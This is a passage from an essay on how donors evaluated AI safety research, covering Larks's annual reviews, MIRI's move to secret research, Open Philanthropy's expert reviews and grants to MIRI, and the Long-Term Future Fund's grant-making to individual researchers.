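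Larks discussed individual papers rather than counting them or giving scores. His 2018 review covers, for example, a paper by Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring what people want from what they do. The paper shows that if people may be irrational in unknown ways, any set of values could explain their behaviour, which Larks considered fairly trivial. But it also shows that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, and he rated the whole paper excellent. He generally did not check proofs, and he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly.

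In 2016 Larks also asked whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would have written the same paper anyway. This test favoured MIRI, whose work nobody else was likely to do. He described MIRI as a long-shot bet on one view of how AI would develop, but "basically irreplaceable" given that view. He gave little weight to outreach, partly because it is hard to tell who deserves credit for a general rise in interest.

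Comparing output with budget gives an average, whereas a donor needs to know what the next dollar will buy. The Future of Humanity Institute did excellent research in Larks's opinion, but it seemed to be short of talented people more than money. He therefore also estimated how urgently each organisation needed funds. In 2018 he used this formula:

years of reserves = (cash + grants) ÷ (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

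Suppose a group has $1 million in hand and an annual budget of $1 million, and a funder has already committed $500,000 a year. The group has to find only the other $500,000 a year, so its reserves would last two years. The formula can mislead if it counts the same promised grant twice, by adding it to the reserves and subtracting it from the budget. By 2020 Larks had stopped subtracting promised grants from the budget and divided cash and pledges by the next year's full budget.

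| Organisation | Cash and pledges, 2020 review | Years of reserves | Cash and pledges, 2021 review | Years of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $13.4m | 2.1 | about $30m | about 5 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $3.9m | 1.8 | about $11m | about 6 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $0.6m | 1.5 | $0.6m | 1.7 |

Larks thought a year of reserves, or about 18 months in later reviews, was enough for most charities. Money held in reserve isn't funding research, and it frees an organisation from having to convince donors of its value. He recognised that a cautious charity could shrink to nothing if donors always wanted it to hold lower reserves than it did. The charity might cut its spending to make the money last, and donors might then decide that it needed even less.

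The worry about accountability is more serious for private research. A group that publishes still faces criticism even with five years of money, but a group with large reserves and no publications answers to almost nobody outside. By the end of 2021 MIRI was close to this position, although it still reported its finances to Larks. The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, published its research but could not share its finances that year, because Oxford University had temporarily banned it from fundraising. Larks found the lack of financial information a serious obstacle too.

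### The dilemma of 2018

Larks had expected MIRI to do some secret research alongside its existing programmes. A month after the November 2018 announcement, he wrote that nearly all of MIRI's programmes had become secret instead, and that he found this very awkward to deal with.

Larks accepted that some safety research should stay private. But funding people who claim to have important secrets attracts charlatans, and refusing to fund them encourages researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to get money. He even wondered whether it was wise to publicise that somebody else was doing secret research.

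MIRI's explanation was plausible. Larks thought its researchers were in the sort of situation where extreme secrecy might be necessary, and if saving the world required secret research, he did not know of anyone much better suited to do it. But a group might also publish nothing because it had produced nothing worth publishing, because its staff were slacking off, or because they were hiding something bad. Another possibility was that "it is fun to fool ourselves into thinking we have exciting secrets".

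These explanations can overlap, since a group can sincerely worry about dangerous ideas and also have failed to find any. This seems to be roughly what happened with MIRI's largest private project, which MIRI described two years later as mostly a failure. Donors in 2018 could therefore lose their money just as completely by funding honest people whose approach did not work as by funding dishonest ones.

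Work can also stay private after the reason for keeping it private has gone. Larks knew of a case from 2010 in which MIRI decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as he knew, it was still unpublished eight years later, and he suggested that perhaps everyone had forgotten about it. Someone has to check whether an old result is still dangerous, and an organisation busy with new work has little reason to do so.

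### Whom a donor could trust

Larks suggested that people of impeccable morals could do the private research, if donors understood and trusted their moral code. He meant people who follow rules such as honesty even when breaking them seems likely to do good. This matters because someone who believes human survival depends on their work could easily persuade themselves that misleading donors is justified. Larks did not think MIRI met this standard, but he said the same of many other organisations.

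Integrity is also of limited use to a donor who wants good research. It protects against lies, but honest people can misjudge their own work, especially if few outsiders criticise it.

A better remedy, which Larks also raised, is for major donors to read the secret work, verify that it deserves support, and then publicly endorse it for smaller donors. Larks was not aware of MIRI doing this.

This is the only one of Larks's suggestions that tests the quality of the research. It needs a reader who understands the work, is free to reject it and will make the verdict public. A foundation can employ such readers, but if it funds all the work itself, it has little reason to persuade anyone else. Larks saw that an organisation whose large donors were insiders might decide it no longer needed small ones.

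Finally, Larks asked whether employees might leak news of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas to themselves. Such leaks could expose a group that was stealing money or pretending to do research. They would do little to expose mediocre research, because employees who believe in a failing approach have nothing to report. The absence of leaks is also weak evidence when an organisation has few staff and they depend on it for their salaries.

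Partial disclosure can sometimes be enough. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave about 3% of the year's money to an unnamed PhD student. Larks was concerned that anonymous grants make it harder for donors to oversee the fund, but he felt fairly confident in this one because the fund had described its purpose, reported no conflicts of interest and used an additional outside reviewer. MIRI's research was much harder to judge because donors knew the people but had little idea of the work.

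### How much should silence count?

Some made-up numbers show how a donor might weigh silence and endorsements. They are an illustration and do not come from Larks.

Suppose a donor thinks a group has a 40% chance of doing strong work. Suppose also that half of strong groups publish nothing, because their work is dangerous or unfinished, and that 90% of weak groups publish nothing. Out of 1,000 such groups, 400 are strong, and 200 of those publish nothing. The other 600 are weak, and 540 of those publish nothing. Only 200 of the 740 groups that publish nothing are strong, so seeing no publications lowers the donor's estimate from 40% to about 27%.

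An insider now reads the private work and endorses 80% of strong groups and 20% of weak ones. That is 160 of the silent strong groups and 108 of the silent weak ones, so an endorsement raises the chance that a silent group is strong to 160 out of 268, or about 60%.

But suppose the insider is a friend of the group, and endorses 95% of strong groups and 70% of weak ones. The endorsement now raises the chance that the group is strong only to 33%. The friend need not be lying. People usually think well of their friends' ideas, and the group may have let the friend read the work because they were already sympathetic.

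| What the donor learns | Chance that the group is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% |
| The group publishes | 77% |
| The group is silent | 27% |
| Silent, and an impartial insider endorses it | 60% |
| Silent, and an impartial insider declines to endorse it | 8% |
| Silent, and a friend endorses it | 33% |
| Silent, and a friend declines to endorse it | 6% |

A donor who can't tell which kind of insider is speaking, and thinks the two equally likely, should estimate about 42%. Learning how the insider knows the group is therefore almost as useful as the endorsement itself. A friend's refusal to endorse the group is strong evidence against it, but donors rarely hear of such refusals because an unimpressed friend will probably say nothing in public.

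A 27% chance may still be worth funding. If strong work from the silent group would be worth three times as much as strong work from a group that publishes, the silent group is a slightly better use of a donation, at 81 against 77. Someone who thought MIRI irreplaceable could reasonably have kept giving for this reason. But the donor also has to take the multiplier of three on trust, and a group's friends are likely to overestimate that too.

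MIRI's silence in 2019 followed from a policy it had announced in 2018, so it gave donors little new information. Years of silence should therefore not count as separate pieces of evidence. If they did, a second silent year would lower the chance from 27% to 17%. Still, a donor might expect a productive private programme to find something safe to release eventually, and could reasonably become more doubtful as the years passed.

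In 2021 Larks drew on insiders' knowledge by asking each organisation he contacted which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily. The question stops groups from naming themselves, though Larks noted that it probably favours organisations that are well known and socially central. A group working in private would also do badly if its peers knew no more about its research than donors did.

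### MIRI in the reviews, and where Larks gave

Larks had donated to MIRI for many years, but in December 2018 he wrote that he could not do so in good faith, given its lack of disclosure. He also mentioned that MIRI had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation he covered, except perhaps the Future of Humanity Institute. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, because the quality and volume of its work had impressed him, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which produced a lot on a small budget.

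This is better evidence that secrecy cost MIRI money than MIRI's later reports of what unnamed donors had said, because Larks gave his reason publicly at the time and had supported MIRI before. But he did not state the amounts, and MIRI's reserves alone might have been enough to change his mind.

Larks's opinion probably influenced other small donors, though nobody measured by how much. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* sent readers interested in AI safety to his review, and told anyone who just wanted his favourites to search the page for "conclusions". Several people also recommended his reviews in the discussion thread *What is the most effective way to donate to AGI XRisk mitigation?* Larks wanted readers to form their own view before seeing his, so in 2018 and 2020 he printed his choices in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one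 13 places along the alphabet.

Larks judged MIRI in his 2020 review much as he had in 2018. He thought it had good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong. He praised three forum posts by its staff, including Garrabrant's new mathematical framework for agents. But he could not endorse funding a large organisation that had offered no tangible evidence for many years. He planned a significant donation to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and another gift to the Long-Term Future Fund. He would probably also give to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps university research groups with hiring and other practical work.

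MIRI announced the failure of its private project just after this review came out. In a note added on 25 December, Larks seems to have confused the failed project with MIRI's older Agent Foundations work. This understandable mistake shows how little even a diligent outsider knew about what MIRI had been doing.

A year later he wrote that the failure had not significantly changed his opinion, because he had never given the secret programme much credit. His caution looks sensible in hindsight because the project failed, but a donor who gives no credit for private research also misses every project that succeeds, and he would have declined to fund this one even if it had worked.

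Larks sometimes missed even MIRI's public work. A reader of the 2021 review asked why he had twice left out Kosoy's theory of reasoning under uncertainty, which MIRI had listed among its most interesting public research of 2020. Larks agreed that he should perhaps have included it. He was covering dozens of organisations in his spare time, so he was bound to miss some work, and small theoretical projects are easier to miss than large laboratories.

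The 2021 review was the last in the series. The reviews had become harder to write as the number of researchers grew, and Larks had a job and a young child. He had also accumulated many conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose because of another ethical obligation, so he told readers to assume that he might be conflicted about every organisation he reviewed. Readers therefore had to take his impartiality partly on trust, much as he had been asked to take MIRI's research on trust. It is unclear whether the growing workload, his other commitments or the conflicts of interest mattered most in ending the series.

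### Work made for assessors

Judging researchers by what they publish may encourage them to produce work that donors can easily assess. Larks acknowledged that, as a non-expert, he found essays much easier to evaluate than technical papers, even though he considered the technical work far more valuable. A group that wanted his support could have responded by writing more essays.

Larks's theory of how the field would succeed makes the problem worse. He thought that identifying and solving interesting problems would bring credibility and prestige, which would attract new people who would solve more problems. Flint, in *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI Alignment Literature Review*, called this model completely wrong. He expected growth through incentives to fill the field with work that distracts people from the central problem, just as it becomes harder to do anything important in a company or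 codebase as it grows. Flint wanted funders to aim for "depth", meaning technical work that advances the understanding of how to build beneficial AI.

A commenter replied that Flint exaggerated the distraction, and reported that someone at MIRI barely read other people's work anyway. The commenter thought the main obstacle to deep work in universities was the pressure to publish constantly. Some independent researchers have left universities partly to escape that pressure, but donors who reward a steady supply of papers could recreate it.

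Writing for assessors can also make good work harder to understand. Larks noticed this in a 2021 paper on learning by imitation. In an informal post, the researchers explained clearly that the work was about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that develop goals of their own. The formal paper never used the term, perhaps because of its reviewers, and Larks found the work's significance much harder to see there.

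In the made-up example, a publication raises the donor's estimate that a group is strong from 40% to 77% only because weak groups seldom publish. If weak groups start publishing as often as strong ones, the donor learns nothing from a publication and the estimate stays at 40%. The donor then has to judge the content, and Flint doubted that anyone could do this quickly. He found it extremely hard to say which research from 2012 had advanced the field, even eight years later.

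Flint praised Larks for forming a judgement without relying on any single measure, and did not accuse him of counting papers. There is little sign that Larks's reviews distorted anyone's research. MIRI kept its policy after he stopped giving, and his donations were presumably small compared with its foundation grants. The objection is stronger against a funder that pays most of a group's salaries.

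Ignoring output is also risky. Larks thought many funders looked for a clever person who "gets it", and he worried that this led them to overfund skilled talkers and their own acquaintances. A researcher who dislikes writing papers may be just as bad at charming donors. Published work at least gives researchers the donor doesn't know a chance at funding, and it lets other people check the donor's judgement.

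In 2018 Larks also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, with no application or further requirements. This would save researchers from writing proposals and donors from guessing what a project would produce. But the researchers would need another income until the work was finished, and Larks could only have rewarded work he could read.

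## A large funder with expert reviewers: Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2020

Unlike Larks, Open Philanthropy could pay experts to read MIRI's papers and could ask to see its unpublished results. It did both in 2016, before making its first grant to MIRI. By 2020 it had awarded MIRI $14.6 million in general support, 71% of it after MIRI adopted its policy of keeping most results private.

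### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff, because it wanted to know whether additional researchers would make valuable contributions. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have worked on with MIRI.

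All five results belonged to the Agent Foundations programme. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove or refute. One reviewer gave the example of a digit of pi that no one has computed. Ordinary probability theory gives the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of 0 or 1, because the answer is fixed, but a sensible person would say about one in ten.

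The other result concerned programs that check proofs about programs like themselves. A program might need to do this before installing a new version of itself, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency. MIRI's paper presented software that partly avoids this limit by using a hierarchy of slightly different systems, each strong enough to show that the one below can be trusted.

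Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) split the four papers, with two advisers reading each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, but it found only one outside reviewer with the right background for the paper on self-checking programs.

The remaining result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and which it asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, wrote reviews of the result after seeing a presentation, but no outsider reviewed it.

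Open Philanthropy asked the two groups different questions. According to an email reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016), the outsiders judged whether the arguments were reasonable, new, difficult and useful for understanding how to reason when some deductions are out of reach. They did not have to judge whether the work would make AI safer. The advisers assessed how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda, and how much more work of this kind would reduce the risk from AI. This division was sensible because a professor can check a proof without having an opinion about superintelligence.

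Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI considered its agenda relevant to safety. Staff and advisers then met for a full day to compare impressions. This was a lot of work for a $500,000 grant, and it made sense mainly because Open Philanthropy expected to give much more to AI safety later.

### What the reviewers thought

The paper on self-checking programs did best. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. Both advisers who read it said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. One rated it about as promising as other safety research, and the other rated it less promising because they expected future AI to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs.

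The paper that did worst was on delayed feedback, or how a system can learn to predict long computations when the answers may arrive arbitrarily late. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof but suspected that the authors could repair them with considerable effort.

The two outside reviewers of this paper disagreed about basic matters. One thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two, while the other thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. One listed earlier research that already allowed for unlimited delays, but the other believed nobody had studied them. Both thought the paper added little. A funder with only one review would have received the same verdict, but no warning that some of the reasons for it were doubtful.

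Reviewers were also lukewarm about "Inductive Coherence", which proposes a standard for probabilities that improve as a system proves more theorems. One professor objected that the method was impossibly slow. An adviser saw little value in the paper but thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood it.

The same adviser also noticed that "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on delayed feedback contained two different ideas of good reasoning, which MIRI was finding difficult to reconcile. Logical induction, the project's best result, does reconcile them, but it was still confidential, so the outside reviewers judged the two papers without seeing it.

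Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the reviewed work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It thought MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It was tentative about the agenda's potential because some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be very valuable if MIRI pursued it well.

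The advisers were more united in thinking that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning underlies all the leading AI systems, so this looks like the most useful judgement in the review.

### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews, Soares had sent Open Philanthropy forecasts of how they would turn out.

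| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviews (bad / middling / good) | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking programs | 25% / 65% / 10% | Very favourable |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Unimpressed |
| Delayed feedback | 35% / 57% / 8% | Unfavourable |
| "Optimal Predictors" (a draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, lukewarm reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the research. But Soares had given the paper that reviewers liked best only a 10% chance of a good outside review, so outsiders were sometimes easier to impress than he expected. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. When one did, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published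 clarifications.

Soares accepted much of the other criticism. He agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delayed feedback was compelling alone, and said he had counted them as a single result. His own top five included a game theory paper that he gave at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but it was not reviewed. The choice of papers therefore probably made MIRI look somewhat worse than its own selection would have.

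A conversation might have resolved some objections. A reviewer asked why MIRI had not tried a standard forecasting method that gives more weight to predictors with better records. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to show this method failing. An expert reading quickly in an unfamiliar area can miss such details, and because the reviews were written, MIRI had no chance to point them out before the reviewer reached a verdict.

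Yudkowsky made a broader objection before the reviews began. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think anyone could have found them. He thought MIRI's complicated proofs showed where it was still confused, and that much of the benefit came from stating a problem clearly enough for others to see that it was unsolved. On this view, how hard a result would be to reproduce is a poor guide to its value.

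He has a point, but trivial work is also easy to reproduce, so a funder would need some other way to tell the two apart. Open Philanthropy had tried asking about relevance, and MIRI did badly on that too.

Soares traced most of the disagreement about relevance to two questions that better reviews of the five papers could not have settled. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also gave basic research a better chance than they did of changing which type of advanced AI people build first.

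### Why Open Philanthropy gave money anyway

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the award to August, and MIRI announced it in September as its largest grant to date.

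One reason was doubt about the review itself. Open Philanthropy had struggled to find people clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI. If the reviewers were wrong, few other funders were likely to step in.

Open Philanthropy also had reasons for the grant that had little to do with the five papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about AI alignment since 2001, when few others were, and the advisers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had drawn people into the field, and its unusual pessimism might help expose problems that others overlooked. It had also just started a second research programme, closer to ordinary machine learning, which might turn out better. Part of the grant compensated senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

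Open Philanthropy also saw reasons to give less. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, and that MIRI's staff had little practical experience with machine learning.

Open Philanthropy chose the amount partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. It expected to give a similar sum to good but not top academic groups, and it explicitly warned that the similar amounts did not mean it valued MIRI's research as highly as theirs. Another donor who saw only the amount could easily have thought it did.

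### One reader and a much larger grant

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. Instead, in October 2017, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This was two and a half times as much per year as before, and Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the change largely to one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and had impressed at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. The second reason was that it had since made more AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would look less like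 a special endorsement.

Logical induction is MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The probabilities improve as more proofs come in. The method learns both logical relations (for example, that two statements cannot both be true) and statistical patterns (for example, that each digit appears about equally often in pi).

This was the result that MIRI had kept confidential during the first review. If it had been ready for outsiders a year earlier, MIRI might have received a larger grant in 2016. Christiano and Dewey had seen a presentation of it, but Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the result was better than MIRI's older work until it could review a written version more thoroughly.

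Still, one favourable opinion is weak evidence if a funder has asked many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of outstanding researchers would be enthusiastic about weak work and 40% about strong work. Enthusiasm from the first person asked quadruples the odds that the work is strong. But if the funder asks ten people, at least one will be enthusiastic 65% of the time when the work is weak and 99% when it is strong. Learning only that somebody was enthusiastic therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked.

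Even after the review, Open Philanthropy was sceptical of the research, based on its advisers' opinions as a whole. It said only that there was now a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". For a claim like that, one enthusiastic expert may matter more than the average opinion, because many good ideas have few supporters at first.

In a personal assessment published the same year, the Open Philanthropy staff member who led its technical safety work put the chance that this kind of theory, if it matured, would significantly help people build safe AI at about 20%. Allowing for other research that might make the theory unnecessary lowered the estimate to about 10%.

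The staff member counted it against MIRI that few AI researchers supported its work, but acknowledged a possible counterexample. Few professional philosophers had advocated for MIRI's work on decision theory either, but the handful who had seriously evaluated it thought highly of it. Even a 10% chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe could be worth several million dollars, so Open Philanthropy could doubt the research and still increase the grant without contradicting itself.

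### A donor who knew the researchers

A private donor read the 2016 review and decided to give to MIRI for the first time. The donor had talked with MIRI's researchers over about three years and had read a fraction of their published work. The donor shared some of Open Philanthropy's reservations but thought the comparison with an unsupervised student was unfair, because it gave too little credit for turning vague problems into precise ones. The donor knew Oxford's mathematics doctoral students well and thought it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented.

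The donor had known MIRI's staff for a long time, and so had evidence that reviewers of single papers could not have. The staff had repeatedly failed to explain why decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. The donor concluded that they sometimes understood something important before they could explain it. Another person who had attended a MIRI workshop described much of what MIRI knew as folklore that was easy to explain at a party but very hard to write down.

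These conversations may also have made the donor too sympathetic. People who discuss a subject with the same group for years tend to adopt some of its assumptions, and the donor disclosed knowing several of MIRI's staff personally. But part of the case for giving to MIRI did not depend on trusting its staff. MIRI had recently missed a fundraising target, while other technical safety work seemed to lack researchers more than money, so a gift to MIRI was more likely to increase the amount of research.

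A second donor, a former MIRI executive, gave that year for similar reasons. The donor worked at Open Philanthropy by then, but not on the MIRI grant.

### Conflicts of interest among the readers

Christiano's position shows why it is hard to separate expertise from personal ties. He was the adviser who knew the subject best, he had worked with MIRI, and he was the most optimistic about its research. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might come from deeper understanding, but it might also have come from having helped develop some of the ideas. He and Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, were the only two people to review the confidential result.

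Leaving out older papers reduced this conflict but could not remove it. The advisers also influenced one another. Asked how important self-checking programs were, one adviser agreed with an essay by Christiano. Another, asked for better approaches than MIRI's to learning with limited computing power, listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt but warned that the list was a very biased sample. Because Open Philanthropy published the reviews anonymously, readers could not tell whether this adviser was recommending their own work.

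Experts can also have interests that count against an applicant. Open Philanthropy and its advisers leaned towards safety research closely tied to the latest machine learning, and Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which builds its models with deep learning. MIRI doubted that anyone could make deep learning systems safe without much better theory. There is no sign that these interests made the reviews dishonest, but experts tend to prefer the approach they have chosen to spend their careers on.

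The outside professors were a partial remedy, since they had less reason to favour either side. But they had little background in AI safety, so Open Philanthropy asked them about the mathematics. It left the most important question, whether the mathematics was relevant, to the advisers, who had the closest ties to the field.

### Grants after the research went private

Open Philanthropy made two more general grants after MIRI's change of policy in November 2018.

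| Award | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50m |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25m |
| February 2019, increased that November | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33m |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85m |

The grant periods overlap, so MIRI sometimes received money from two grants at once. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, supplied $6,243,750 of the last grant, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020). Open Philanthropy had expected Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, to provide the rest, but it abandoned the partnership with him and other funders paid instead.

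A committee of Open Philanthropy's staff and trusted outside advisers set the size of both grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains the procedure. Members read material the organisations had submitted, met to discuss it, and then each divided a fixed budget among several grantees. They could also vote to save some for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged their allocations.

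Averaging lets a member with an unusual opinion influence the grant. If four members would give an organisation $1 million and a fifth would give it $6 million, the organisation receives $2 million, whereas under a majority vote it would receive $1 million. Averaging therefore suits research whose value most people cannot see. But one member who is too close to a grantee can also raise the grant considerably, and Open Philanthropy did not publish the individual votes on MIRI.

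Open Philanthropy's public explanations of its 2019 and 2020 grants were very short. Both times, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had determined the final figure. It did not discuss MIRI's new secrecy or mention anyone who had read the private research. Someone may have read it in confidence, but the only recorded case of Open Philanthropy's reviewers examining a confidential result is logical induction in 2016.

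That case shows such a review was practical. Two people attended a presentation, wrote their opinions, and kept the result private until MIRI was ready to discuss it. Repeating this in 2019 would have cost little compared with a grant of several million dollars, though MIRI might have refused or had nothing ready to show. It is also unclear how much a reviewer would have learned. They might have noticed that progress was slow, but Soares had already told donors so in his 2019 appeal.

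Open Philanthropy said it introduced the committee partly because it found it hard to understand these grantees well enough to hold them accountable, given how much of their funding it provided. It also wrote in 2019 that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations were deeper than they were. In February 2022 it disbanded the committee and passed the work to two of its teams.

The warning applied especially to MIRI. Open Philanthropy published a long report on its 2016 review with the smallest of the four grants, but only two paragraphs of explanation with the largest, for $7.7 million. A small donor who remembered the professors and Dewey's 100 hours might have assumed that experts had also approved the research behind the largest grant. The expert opinions on record all concerned work MIRI had done by 2017, before most of its results became private.

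## Small grants to single researchers: the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund

Open Philanthropy spent more than 100 hours on its first review of MIRI. No funder has time to do that for every researcher who asks for $30,000. From 2017 until August 2026, researchers seeking grants of that size could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, which pools donations and lets specialists choose the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million, many of them to individuals working on AI safety.

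Most of the fund's managers worked part-time and had main jobs in research or running organisations. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. It received about 830 applications in 2022. At that staffing level, the managers could spend three to four hours on each application if they did nothing else.

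### How the fund judged an application

Anyone could apply at any time through a short online form. Applicants had to show that they could do the work, but they didn't need publications. Experience, credentials or an unusually good application could be enough.

The managers first rejected applications that were outside the fund's scope or clearly too weak. At one point this removed about 40% of them, though by 2022 it was closer to a quarter. Each remaining application went to a lead manager, who read it in detail and often interviewed the applicant or asked questions by email. The manager might also read the applicant's earlier work, contact referees or consult outside experts. The manager then wrote a short assessment and scored the application.

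The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, and in 2020 an application needed an average of about 2.5 to succeed. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the size of the grant. EA Funds' animal welfare fund used the same threshold, on a scale from −5 for an actively harmful project to +5.

Managers rarely calculated costs and benefits explicitly. One guessed they did so for 5–20% of grants. Another had made estimates for whole classes of grant, such as independent research, and applied rules of thumb to individual cases.

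A third manager compared each proposal with a grant that was only just worth making. If such a grant typically cost $20,000 and a new applicant wanted $60,000, the manager would ask whether the new project was likely to do more good than three of the smaller ones. This method is quick and accounts for cost, but it depends on the manager having a consistent idea of what a barely acceptable grant looks like.

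References mattered most when the applicant had little finished work. In March 2023 the fund gave $167,480 to four people to extend a method for detecting whether a language model believes what it writes. The manager thought their ideas were reasonable but not amazing, and noted that none of them had an established research record. The manager became much more enthusiastic because of strong references from two researchers, one of whom had helped develop the original method.

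Strangers can apply through an open form, but they may have no one to vouch for them. These four had met their referees through MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. An equally able applicant who had worked alone would have had to persuade the manager in an interview.

### Short grants at 70% of industry pay

A guest manager said the fund usually offered people who wanted to try alignment research about six months' pay at 70% of what they could earn in industry. It would continue its support if the work went well. The manager said the 70% rate was "basically to prevent grift".

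Another manager, Oliver Habryka, said that talented people would take industry jobs if the fund paid too little, but that paying too much would attract people who expected little supervision and thought they could get away without showing much progress.

The managers used the rule as a guide. They estimated the applicant's industry pay, took 70% of it and compared the result with the amount requested. They granted the request if the two were close, and otherwise might adjust it, more often down than up. The guest manager would probably offer less than 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, and 100% or more to someone who could earn only $50,000. The applicant's needs and the quality of the research also mattered.

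The discount deters only people who could earn the industry salary. Suppose the fund thinks an applicant could earn $150,000 a year and therefore offers $105,000. If the best job the applicant could get pays $90,000, the grant pays $15,000 more than that job. The fund was most likely to overestimate the earnings of people who had no record, whose motives it could also judge least well.

For an honest applicant, the sacrifice could be larger than 30%. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Without that adjustment, $105,000 was equivalent to a salary of $75,000–$87,500.

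Renewals were harder to get than first grants. In *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), an earlier question session, one manager said the fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, but did not want to renew them once they had clearly failed. Employers are more cautious because firing people is unpleasant and bad for morale. A short grant lets a risky candidate build a portfolio that an employer can inspect.

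The managers disagreed about whether people should work this way for long. The same manager thought it was hard to do great work alone, and wanted a good argument that no organisation would suit the applicant. Others worried more about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities. One reader pointed out that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so scarce that failing to get one was little guide to a person's ability, and a second manager agreed.

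Short grants suit experiments better than theory. A programmer can often produce a working result in six months, while a mathematician may spend that time discovering that an approach fails. The donor risks only half a year of funding, but the researcher has to show progress when there may not be any yet.

### Three researchers the fund supported

In November 2020 the fund gave $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy for her mathematical theory of how AI systems learn and how to align them. Habryka, who evaluated the application, wrote that he had not managed to fully understand her research programme. He relied mainly on strongly positive references from researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. He had also read many of her comments on other people's research and thought them excellent.

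Reading those comments was a clever way to test a researcher whose main work he couldn't follow. He could tell from them that she understood the alignment problem, but not whether her own theory was correct.

In April 2023 the fund gave Kosoy another $100,000 to cover half her pay for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. Habryka still knew little about the central theory and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. She had published a series of posts since the first grant, and in 2022 another grantee had received $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism, her theory of reasoning under uncertainty. That grant is some evidence that other researchers found the theory worth learning. Although the work was public, the fund still depended on references.

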